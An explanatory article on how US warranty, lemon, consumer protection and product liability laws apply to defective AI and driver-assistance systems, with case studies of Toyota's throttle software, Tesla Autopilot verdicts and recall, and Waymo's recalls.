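# Consumer Protection, Lemon Laws and Product Liability as Enforcement Against Defective AI Systems

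## What do warranty, lemon, consumer protection and product liability laws each cover?

American law has no single statute on defective products, so buyers and injured people rely on four bodies of law that developed separately. Warranty law enforces the promises that come with a sale. Lemon laws entitle the buyer of a car that nobody can repair to a refund or another car. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and product liability law makes companies pay when a defective product injures someone.

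All four kinds of law predate modern artificial intelligence, and a claimant can use any of them without waiting for a regulator to write safety rules for the product. Lawyers and state attorneys general have therefore used them in disputes over chatbots and over driver assistance systems, the software that steers, brakes or accelerates a car while a human remains responsible for driving. Whether such claims lead AI developers to make their systems safer depends heavily on which body of law applies. The rules described here are the usual American ones, though states depart from them on many points.

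| | What triggers it | Who may sue | Which loss counts | What the claimant must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty law | A product falls short of a promise or of a minimum standard of quality | The buyer, sometimes later owners | Lost value and resulting costs | The warranty, the breach, notice to the seller, the loss | Money; sometimes return of the goods |
| Lemon law | The maker cannot repair a serious fault under warranty | The buyer or lessee, usually of a new car | The price paid and the costs of owning a bad car | The fault and a reasonable number of failed repairs | Refund or replacement; in some states a penalty and legal fees |
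| Consumer protection law | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Public agencies and, in most states, consumers | Money lost through the practice; agencies often need show no individual loss | The practice and, in private suits, usually a loss that it caused | Court orders, refunds, penalties, sometimes damages |
| Product liability | A defective product causes physical harm | Anyone it harms, buyer or not | Injury, death, damage to other property | The defect and that it caused the harm | Damages, including for pain and suffering |

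### Warranties, and why a market needs them

An express warranty is a specific promise about what a product is or does. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that states have adopted in varying forms. Under it, a seller who states a fact about the goods gives an express warranty if the statement becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even without the word "guarantee", as Justia's *Lemon Law for Consumers* explains. An implied warranty is a minimum standard that the law adds to a sale even if nobody mentions it, chiefly that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller can usually disclaim it, for instance by selling a used car "as is".

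"The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, is the classic account of what goes wrong when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are bad. Owners would sell a good one for $10,000 and a bad one for $5,000, and buyers would pay $12,000 and $6,000 if they could tell which was which. Every car could then be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer no more than the average value, $9,000, and at that price the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers learn that only bad cars are for sale, and the price drops to $6,000 or less. This can happen even if no seller lies, as long as sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof suggested guarantees as one remedy, because they shift the risk of a hidden fault to the seller, who is better placed to know about it.

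A disclaimer buried in a guarantee weakens it, and Congress addressed that problem in the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975. The Act does not require companies to give a warranty, but a company that gives a written one on a consumer product must disclose its terms in plain language. The company may not disclaim the implied warranties, though under a "limited" warranty it may shorten them to match the written one. If it labels the warranty "full", it must also offer a refund or replacement after a reasonable number of failed repairs. A consumer who wins can recover legal fees. The Act leaves state warranty rights in place, and most claims under it depend on state law for their substance. A class action under the Act (one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same claim) needs at least 100 named plaintiffs to proceed in federal court.

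### One lemon claim, step by step

Lemon laws put numbers on the vague duty to repair. They differ from state to state in the vehicles they cover, how long protection lasts and how many repair attempts a maker gets. California's lemon law, the Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act of 1970, covers consumer goods in general and has stricter rules for cars.

In January 2011, Lisa Niedermeier paid about $40,000 for a new Jeep Wrangler. Almost at once it began to jerk, grind and give off noxious gases, and the faults affected its braking, acceleration and turning. She took it to the manufacturer's authorised repairers 16 times over four years, and it was out of service for 75 days, according to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Niedermeier v. FCA US LLC* (Justice Evans, 2024).

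Her claim had to begin with a nonconformity, a failure to match the warranty. For cars, the Act counts only a failure that substantially impairs the vehicle's use, value or safety to the buyer, as defined in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 26 (Umberg)* (2025), an analysis of a later amendment. An owner can demand a warranty repair for rattling trim, but a rattle will rarely justify a refund.

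The manufacturer then gets a reasonable number of attempts to repair the fault. Rather than leave "reasonable" entirely to argument, the legislature created a presumption in the buyer's favour, which applies if one of the following happens within 18 months of delivery or 18,000 miles, whichever comes first:

- the repairers have had two or more tries at a fault likely to cause death or serious injury;
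- they have had four or more tries at any other substantial fault;
- the car has been out of service for repairs for more than 30 days in total.

For the two routes that count repair attempts, the buyer may also have to notify the manufacturer directly. The presumption is rebuttable, so the manufacturer can try to show that it had no fair chance to fix the car. A buyer who falls outside the presumption can prove in other ways that the manufacturer had a reasonable number of chances. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3203. Reasonable Number of Repair Opportunities* (2025), also quotes an appeal ruling that the buyer only has to give the manufacturer the opportunity to repair the car. The buyer does not bear the consequences if the mechanic cannot find the problem, which matters for faults that come and go.

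Once reasonable attempts have failed, the manufacturer must promptly replace the car or refund the price, and the buyer may insist on the refund. (For other consumer goods, the choice between the two belongs to the manufacturer.) The refund includes sales tax, registration fees and costs such as towing and rental cars. Against this the manufacturer may deduct something for the use the buyer got from the car before the trouble started. The text of section 1793.2 of the Civil Code, on Counsel Stack, fixes the sum:

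deduction = price × miles driven before the first repair visit ÷ 120,000

If an owner first brings in a $40,000 car for repair at 12,000 miles, the deduction is $40,000 × 12,000 ÷ 120,000, or $4,000, which leaves a refund of $36,000 before taxes, fees and incidental costs. Each mile before the first visit costs the owner a third of a dollar. Later miles don't count, so the deduction stays at $4,000 even if the car has done 50,000 miles by the time the cheque arrives. If the owner had waited until 30,000 miles to report the fault, the deduction would have been $10,000. Owners therefore get more back if they report problems early, and the manufacturer can't increase the deduction by dragging out the repairs.

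Manufacturers sometimes refuse to pay. Niedermeier asked FCA for a buyback three times between April and June 2015, and it declined each time. She traded in the Jeep that October and sued a year later. A jury awarded her $39,584.43 in damages: the purchase price with taxes and charges ($39,799) plus other losses ($5,000), less a deduction for use ($5,214.57). It also found that FCA had willfully broken the Act and added a civil penalty of one and a half times her damages ($59,376.65), for a total of $98,961.08.

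*Civil Code section 1794*, as published by Public.Law, caps the penalty for willful violations at two times the damages and excludes it from class actions, so owners can win it only in individual suits. A second penalty of the same size does not require willfulness. To claim it, the buyer must first send the manufacturer a written demand and wait 30 days. A manufacturer that runs a qualifying dispute resolution programme is not liable for this penalty.

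FCA argued on appeal that the court should subtract the $19,000 Niedermeier received for trading in the Jeep before calculating the penalty, which would have cut her award to $51,461.07. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the legislature had not included trade-in credit in its list of permitted deductions, and because FCA's own failure to buy the car back had forced the trade.

A buyer who wins recovers reasonable legal fees from the manufacturer, and a buyer who loses does not pay the manufacturer's lawyers. Without that rule, few lawyers would take a dispute over one car to trial. The fees can be much larger than the claim. In a case against Ford, recorded in an appeal opinion on the California Courts website, a jury awarded the buyers the truck's $47,715.60 price, a $30,000 civil penalty and $150,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge then added $643,615 for their lawyers,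 and Ford appealed.

### The fight over AB 1755

Lemon lawsuits in California rose from about 4,500 in 2015 to 14,892 in 2022 and 22,655 in 2023, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *AB 1755 Kalra* (2024), and nearly a tenth of all civil filings in Los Angeles County were lemon cases. In response, General Motors and the state's main association of consumer lawyers negotiated a bill, with judges' support. Two legislators put it into a stalled bill on child support in the last weeks of the 2024 session, and it passed as AB 1755.

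AB 1755 shortened the time to sue. Courts had applied a four-year limit from the state's Commercial Code (Franich and Hyman, 2019), and if a warranty covered future performance, the four years began only when the buyer discovered or should have discovered the breach. AB 1755 gives the buyer one year after the warranty expires and no more than six years after delivery, with short extensions for events such as time in the repair shop. If an owner with a three-year warranty learns at the end of the third year that the dealer cannot fix the car, she has until the end of the fourth year to sue, instead of the end of the seventh under the old rule.

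It also changed the procedure. An owner who wants a civil penalty must send the manufacturer a written demand at least 30 days before suing and must still have the car. If the manufacturer offers a refund or replacement within 30 days of receiving the demand, and completes it within 60, the owner cannot seek the penalty. An owner who wants only the refund and legal fees can sue without sending a demand. Both sides must exchange a fixed set of documents within 60 days of the manufacturer's answer to the suit and attend mediation within 150.

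GM, Ford and Stellantis, the successor to FCA, supported the bill, saying it would bring faster relief to owners and the courts. Toyota, Honda, Volkswagen and others, which face far fewer suits, objected to it. They argued that it would enrich plaintiffs' lawyers, who could collect fees even when the manufacturer had fully complied, and that it let owners dispose of the car, the main piece of evidence.

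On the other side, consumer groups opposed the bill. The most prominent, Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, argued that it moved the burden from manufacturers, who already had a duty to buy lemons back, to owners, most of whom have no lawyer and would not know to send a formal demand. The groups also objected that a six-year cap undercuts the eight- and ten-year warranties on electric car batteries. The Assembly committee answered that an owner whose battery fails in year seven can still sue for breach of contract. That is true, but the owner loses the statutory refund and the penalty, the parts of the Act manufacturers have most reason to fear.

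Supporters of the bill blamed the surge in filings on slow procedure and aggressive lawyers, while consumer groups blamed the cars. In Westside Connect's *California lawmakers scramble to fix ‘lemon’ vehicle law*, the consumer groups attribute more than 70% of the state's lemon cases to four companies, GM, Stellantis, Nissan and Ford. That figure does not adjust for how many cars each company sold, so it does not show which side is right. Still, lawyers can sue Toyota under the same fee rule but do so much less often, which is hard to explain by their incentives alone.

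Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1755 but asked for a second bill to make it optional, and in April 2025 he signed that bill, SB 26. Manufacturers can now opt in to the AB 1755 rules for five years at a time, and the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *New Lemon Law Procedures* warns that they cannot revoke the choice. Manufacturers that stay out remain under the older rules. By December 2025, Ford, GM and dozens of makers of motorcycles and recreational vehicles had opted in and Toyota and Honda had not, CalMatters (2025) reported, so a Californian's rights now depend on the brand of car. The companies that owners sue most often have largely opted in to the shorter deadlines.

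Early experience supports part of the consumer groups' worry. Fonseca-Kamana (2026), in *Mastering lemon-law mediation and the binding arbitration of attorney fees*, reports that many owners still ask for a buyback by phoning customer service, which does not start the 30-day clock, and then wait for months. She also describes manufacturers that offer a flat $1,500 for a lawyer's work before suit and force any dispute into arbitration. GM claimed to have had 218 such fee arbitrations in 2025 and 149 in the first two months of 2026. She writes that some lawyers now turn away these early claims. Fonseca-Kamana represents lemon owners and has a stake in the fees, but the arbitration figures come from GM.

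Newsom also suggested in his signing message that the lemon law may need updating, since it dates from a time when cars had no computers, whereas some now have as many as 100 (California Air Resources Board, *Assembly Bill 1755 (Kalra, Ash), Civil Actions*, 2024). The legislature has not acted on this suggestion.

### Deceptive selling

Warranty and lemon claims depend on a sale and a promise. Consumer protection law governs how a company treats the public, and a company can break it by misleading people about the price or risks in its advertising, even if the product works. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but consumers cannot sue under it. Every state has a similar statute, which the attorney general enforces and consumers can usually sue under too.

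California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act requires a buyer who wants damages to write to the company at least 30 days before suing, identify the violation and demand a correction, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1782*. Buyers often sue under several of these laws over a single fault, and a court may dismiss some claims while allowing others. Hyundai Tucson drivers brought a proposed class action over an automatic emergency braking system they called defective. A federal judge in California dismissed their claims under the state's unfair competition law but let the warranty and fraud claims proceed, according to Law360's *Hyundai Must Face Trimmed Claims On Braking System*.

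### Physical harm and the economic loss rule

Product liability does not depend on a contract. Its modern American form goes back to *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which the California Supreme Court ruled for a man hit in the head by a piece of wood thrown from a power tool his wife had given him. Although he had bought nothing from the manufacturer, the court held the company strictly liable, meaning he did not have to prove carelessness, only that the tool was defective and had injured him.

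Lawyers sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design in a particular unit, such as a cracked weld. A design defect is a danger in every unit that comes from the design itself. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Courts use competing tests for design defects, and those tests are hard to apply to a system that fails only some of the time.

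Courts use the economic loss rule to keep strict liability from displacing warranty law. Under this rule, a person who has lost only money, with no injury and no damage to other property, generally cannot sue in product liability and has to rely on warranty. The California Supreme Court set out the principle in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a case about a truck that bounced so violently that its owner could not use it properly for his haulage business. He recovered his money because the manufacturer had given an express warranty. The court reasoned that a manufacturer should be liable to everyone for products that endanger people, but liable for how well a product performs only to the extent that it promised performance. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for maritime cases in 1986, and most states follow some version of the rule.

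If a car's brakes fail and it hits a garage, the garage's owner can claim for the wall under product liability law, but in most US states the car's owner must rely on the warranty for damage to the car. Some states make an exception when the product destroys itself in a sudden and dangerous accident. European law is similar. The EU's product liability directives exclude damage to the defective product itself, and the buyer claims instead against the seller, who is liable for faults that existed at delivery and become apparent within two years.

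Under the rule, a company that pays for an AI system and gets useless output has suffered economic loss, so its rights are mostly those in its contract, subject to any disclaimers the developer included. A pedestrian hit by a car that software is steering can sue for the injury without having a contract with anyone involved.

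## What happened when car software injured people?

When software controls a car's throttle or steering, most of the evidence that a defect caused a crash is in code and driving data that the company holds. Few such cases have reached a jury, and plaintiffs have won some and lost others.

### Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator could stick or catch on a floor mat. Some drivers whose cars had sped up on their own suspected the electronics instead. In these cars, sensors read the position of the pedal and a computer opens the throttle, so a software fault could in principle open it when the driver wasn't pressing the pedal. In February 2010 members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, to find out whether that had happened.

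NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers, who analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic radiation. The National Academies report that the agency also reviewed its whole database of complaints about unintended acceleration, along with warranty data and crash investigations. NASA found no evidence of an electronic defect, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, and the government continued to treat pedals and floor mats as the only known causes. NASA's engineers also wrote that not finding such a defect did not mean one could not occur.

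Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy on the plaintiffs' side, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. Beasley Allen, a law firm that later sued Toyota, alleged that the company had withheld important source code from NASA and misdescribed the memory protection in the Camry's throttle system. No second government study tested the firm's allegations.

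Lawsuits let other engineers read the code. Lawyers for people suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software built into machines, half a year after he blogged about the NASA report. According to Barr's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he could then read Toyota's engine source code directly, and from January 2012 he led a team of seven engineers in reviewing it.

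Their work reached a jury in *Bookout v. Toyota*. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when she found she could not stop. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks of 100 and 50 feet, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. The car still ran down the ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. The crash seriously injured Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

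Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The skid marks show that she was trying to stop, but not which pedal she was pressing, since a driver who has confused the pedals will also reach for the parking brake. Her lawyers therefore needed evidence from the car's code. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr and a second software expert testified that the Camry's throttle system was defective and dangerous, and that bugs and gaps in its safeguards had led to the crash.

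In the failure they described, a glitch corrupts a value in the computer's memory, which stops one of the small programs running there. If that program controls the throttle, the throttle can stay open whatever the driver does with the accelerator. Backup checks should notice this and cut the power, but Barr's team concluded that they could miss it. The fault leaves no trace after the driver turns off the engine, so the experts could not produce a record of it from Bookout's car. They could show only that the software could fail this way, and argue that this was the most likely explanation.

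In October 2013 the jury accepted that argument and awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It was the first jury to blame electronics for a Toyota's sudden acceleration, according to International Business Times' *Oklahoma Jury Finds Toyota Liable For Sudden Acceleration Fault*. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* covered a product liability claim, a separate claim of deceit, and punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate a victim. The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", so a hearing on punitive damages was due next, but Toyota settled within hours, before it began. Toyota had won a similar trial in California earlier that month, according to *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death*.

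The verdict was small for a company of Toyota's size, but it led Toyota to begin negotiating confidential settlements in hundreds of other injury suits within two months. Toyota had already agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion with owners who said the affair had cut the value of their cars. In March 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal case, in which prosecutors accused it of misleading the public about pedals and floor mats but made no allegation about software. Because Toyota settled, no appeal court ruled on the theory that persuaded the Oklahoma jury.

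### Autopilot in front of juries

Unlike the Toyota drivers, who said that software had overridden them, Tesla's drivers chose to switch Autopilot on. Autopilot combines lane-keeping steering with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. When a driver crashes on Autopilot, Tesla's usual defence is that the driver failed to watch the road or take over.

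Tesla won the first two trials, both in California in 2023. Justine Hsu's Model S had hit a kerb while on Autopilot on a Los Angeles street in 2019, and she said the airbag had broken her jaw. She asked for more than $3 million. Tesla answered that it had told drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets, and in April the jury awarded her nothing.

The October trial, in Riverside County, concerned a crash that killed Micah Lee and badly injured his two passengers when his Model 3 left a highway at 65 mph and hit a palm tree. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million. They said Autopilot had steered the car off the road, and cited a 2017 internal Tesla analysis that listed incorrect steering commands as a risk. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot had been on. The jury found no manufacturing defect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla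 to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the jurors cleared the company easily because of Lee's drinking, though three of the twelve voted against Tesla.

*Benavides v. Tesla* involved bystanders and a different legal theory. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither victim had agreed to rely on Autopilot, and McGee did not deny that he had looked away.

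Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, two questions remained. The first was whether the design was defective because drivers could switch on Autopilot in unsafe places and the car did too little to check that they were paying attention. The second, which bore on punitive damages, was whether Tesla's marketing had suggested abilities the system lacked.

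Tesla's warnings about where to use Autopilot helped the company against Hsu but hurt it in this case. A company that knows its system is unsuited to ordinary roads can say so in a manual or program the car not to engage the system there. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reports that the jury concluded Tesla had let drivers engage Autopilot on roads that were not highways.

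Tesla repeatedly denied having certain records from the crash until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found them, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla called the verdict "wrong" and said that the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day and that the plaintiffs had invented a story blaming the car.

On 1 August 2025 the jury set the compensatory damages at $129 million and divided the fault, 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla, The Express Tribune (2025) reported. Tesla owed only its own share, and McGee, who had settled separately, was not a defendant:

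$129 million × 0.33 = about $42.6 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Jurors could award punitive damages only if they found gross negligence, which the judge defined as recklessness amounting to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). She told them to consider what Tesla knew, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had, and not to award a sum that would destroy it financially. The $200 million was about 0.02% of Tesla's market value of about $1 trillion.

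Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overrule the jury, order a new trial or change the judgment. According to the CarComplaints report *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla objected that the plaintiffs had told the jury about unrelated crashes, and argued that one driver's recklessness did not prove that the company had acted with reckless disregard. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial record supported the verdict, according to Hoodline (2026).

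Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026 in the federal appeals court that covers Florida. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit under Florida law. They argued that very large punitive awards deter useful innovation.

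The cap would reduce the award only if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The $200 million in punitive damages is about 1.6 times the full $129 million, well within the limit, but about 4.7 times the $42.6 million that Tesla owes. A cap based on Tesla's share would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million, three quarters of which would still be punitive.

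Since the verdict, Tesla has settled at least one Autopilot lawsuit before it reached a jury. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck at 70 mph on a California freeway, about 12 minutes after he had engaged Autopilot. His family argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to believe the car would drive itself. Tesla answered that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims based on Elon Musk's statements, including one that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. CarScoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported that Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms.

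### What seems to have decided the cases

Juries don't publish reasons, and companies tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so a handful of verdicts supports only modest conclusions. Access to evidence is the clearest difference between the plaintiffs who won and those who lost. In Oklahoma, the plaintiffs' experts had spent well over a year on the source code. In Miami, the plaintiffs had a forensic specialist who could recover data the company said it did not have. The plaintiffs in Lee's case could not establish that Autopilot had been on.

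Car data can also clear the company. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, found that a Tesla driver in Texas had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor before his car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Good records would help whichever side is right, but the company has them first. Even NHTSA, which requires companies to report crashes involving driver assistance systems, has received reports from Tesla late. It opened an audit of the delays, which Tesla blamed on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025). Plaintiffs need engineers to make up for the company's advantage, and hiring them is so expensive that this kind of suit is mostly limited to deaths and severe injuries.

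Whether the driver was at fault mattered less than how that fault fit the plaintiffs' argument. Lee's side claimed that the software had steered the car off the road, so evidence that Lee had been drinking gave the jury another explanation for why it left the road. In Benavides, the plaintiffs conceded that the driver, McGee, was distracted and argued that Tesla should have designed for distraction, so evidence of his carelessness also illustrated the danger they were describing. The jury held McGee responsible for two thirds of the harm but still decided that Tesla should pay. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) took the result as a sign that blaming the driver may not persuade juries, but warned that the award might not survive the appeal.

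Tesla's public statements about Autopilot did the most to increase the damages in the Miami case. Without punitive damages, which the plaintiffs tied to those statements, Tesla would owe about $43 million. Such statements can hurt a company even when its manual is accurate, because a jury may decide that drivers listened to the chief executive and did not read the manual. Buyers who were never injured have relied on similar statements to seek refunds.

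### How a recall works

Bookout and the Benavides family each waited more than six years for a verdict, and neither verdict obliged the company to change a single car. Changing the cars is the job of the recall system, which Congress created in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. It runs in steps:

1. **Finding the defect.** The manufacturer may notice a problem itself, or NHTSA may see a pattern in complaints and crash reports. The agency can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade it to an engineering analysis, and demand data along the way.
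2. **Deciding.** The law covers defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in one. Usually the manufacturer makes the decision, often after the agency has made plain what it expects. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after a public hearing and defend the order in court.
3. **Reporting.** Within five working days the manufacturer must send NHTSA a report on the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. NHTSA publishes it.
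4. **Telling owners.** The manufacturer writes to every registered owner, normally within 60 days.
5. **Fixing the car free of charge.** The manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation, and it nearly always chooses repair. If the repair is inadequate after a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price. The right to a free remedy ends once a car is 15 years old.
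6. **Showing progress.** The manufacturer reports how many vehicles it has fixed. In a letter about one recall, NHTSA (2026) asked for eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones.

A manufacturer that reports a defect late can be fined. Toyota paid nearly $33 million in civil penalties after NHTSA investigated whether the company had reported its pedal and floor mat defects in time. The duty to replace or refund after a failed repair resembles a lemon law, except that NHTSA enforces it. Owners can petition NHTSA to act, but courts have not let them sue under the Act to force a recall. The Act applies only to motor vehicles and their equipment, and no US statute places a comparable duty on chatbot developers to declare and repair defects.

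### Tesla's two million cars

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot began in August 2021 with eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer, its steering function, had met stationary emergency vehicles. It grew into a review of 956 crashes, which the agency summarised in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash had nothing to do with the inquiry. The other 467 fell into three patterns:

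- in 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard;
- in 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet;
- in 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer without meaning to.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in them. Without alleging a bug, NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, because the system was easy to engage and inspired confidence while its checks on the driver were weak. The Miami jury accepted a similar argument the following year.

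Tesla met with NHTSA several times between October and December 2023, decided on a recall on 5 December, and filed its report on the last permitted day. Tesla's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), covers all 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer built up to 7 December 2023. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It said it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

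The remedy was a software update sent remotely. It made the visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, added checks when drivers used it off highways, and locked drivers out of it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update started to reach cars around the day Tesla filed the recall. Letters to owners were due in February 2024, weeks after many of them had received the update.

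Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls have reached a larger share of the affected cars. Recalls that require a garage visit commonly leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired.

It is unclear whether the update made anyone safer. In April 2024, on the day NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes since the update and concerns from the agency's tests of updated cars. Tesla had also told the agency that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily undo it. The agency wanted Tesla to explain why it had released further updates for related problems without including them in the recall. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the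 update failed, because nobody expected it to prevent every crash and the document gives no rate for comparison. The investigation appears to be still open.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has no human driver to blame. It owns its whole fleet, so it can diagnose a fault and install a fix without involving any customer. It still files recalls because the Act applies to driving software as vehicle equipment. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 vehicles that could run into gates and chains. Its later recalls cover most or all of the fleet. Waymo's own accounts are in three NHTSA filings, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, covers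 the two recalls from November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Events behind it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | 12 traffic citations, no collisions | Software update, finished three weeks before the filing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | One empty car drove on into floodwater | Limits on when and where the cars could drive; final fix in development |
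| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | 13 entries in April and May | Freeway pause, then an update finished on 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions or injuries | Freeway rides stopped; no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | One collision | Software update, finished on 6 November |

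The school bus fault came from a software update that Waymo rolled out widely in September 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and for years this caused no known problems at school buses. The update changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo recorded the first case on 22 September, traced the cause in October and finished correcting the fleet by 17 November. The update channel that introduced the fault also lets a company repair every car in two weeks.

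NHTSA had already opened an inquiry after a media report of a single incident. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, including one in which a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were travelling. NHTSA correspondence shows that the head of the agency's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. NHTSA formally demanded data on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a day after Waymo's safety board had decided on the recall.

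Waymo's school bus fix may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations it knew of had happened after Waymo declared the repair complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations, in addition to the 19 in Austin. Waymo answered that it had not received a school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo receives a citation only if someone catches the violation, so this is weaker evidence than a count of violations from its own logs would be.

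Freeway closures followed a similar pattern. Waymo restricted freeway driving after seven of its cars drove between cones into active construction lanes in the San Francisco area on 18 May 2026. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June with software meant to recognise such zones and slow down in them, but its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November to reduce the risk, and three days later three cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

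Each of these fixes covered the situations the engineers had identified, and the cars then failed in similar ones. A cracked weld stays fixed once a garage replaces it, but neither the company nor the agency can easily tell when a fault is gone from a driving system that learned much of its behaviour from data. Counting updated vehicles in a recall report does not show whether the fault is gone. Waymo says its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

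### What recalls can do that lawsuits cannot

Almost all of these recalls happened without an injury. If a Waymo illegally passes a child's school bus, the parent has no product liability claim, because nobody was hurt, and no warranty claim, because the parent bought nothing. NHTSA could act without an injury or a purchase. After one empty car encountered floodwater in April 2026, Waymo restricted the fleet the same day and decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA also investigates injuries. When a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the agency opened an investigation within the month, recorded in its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

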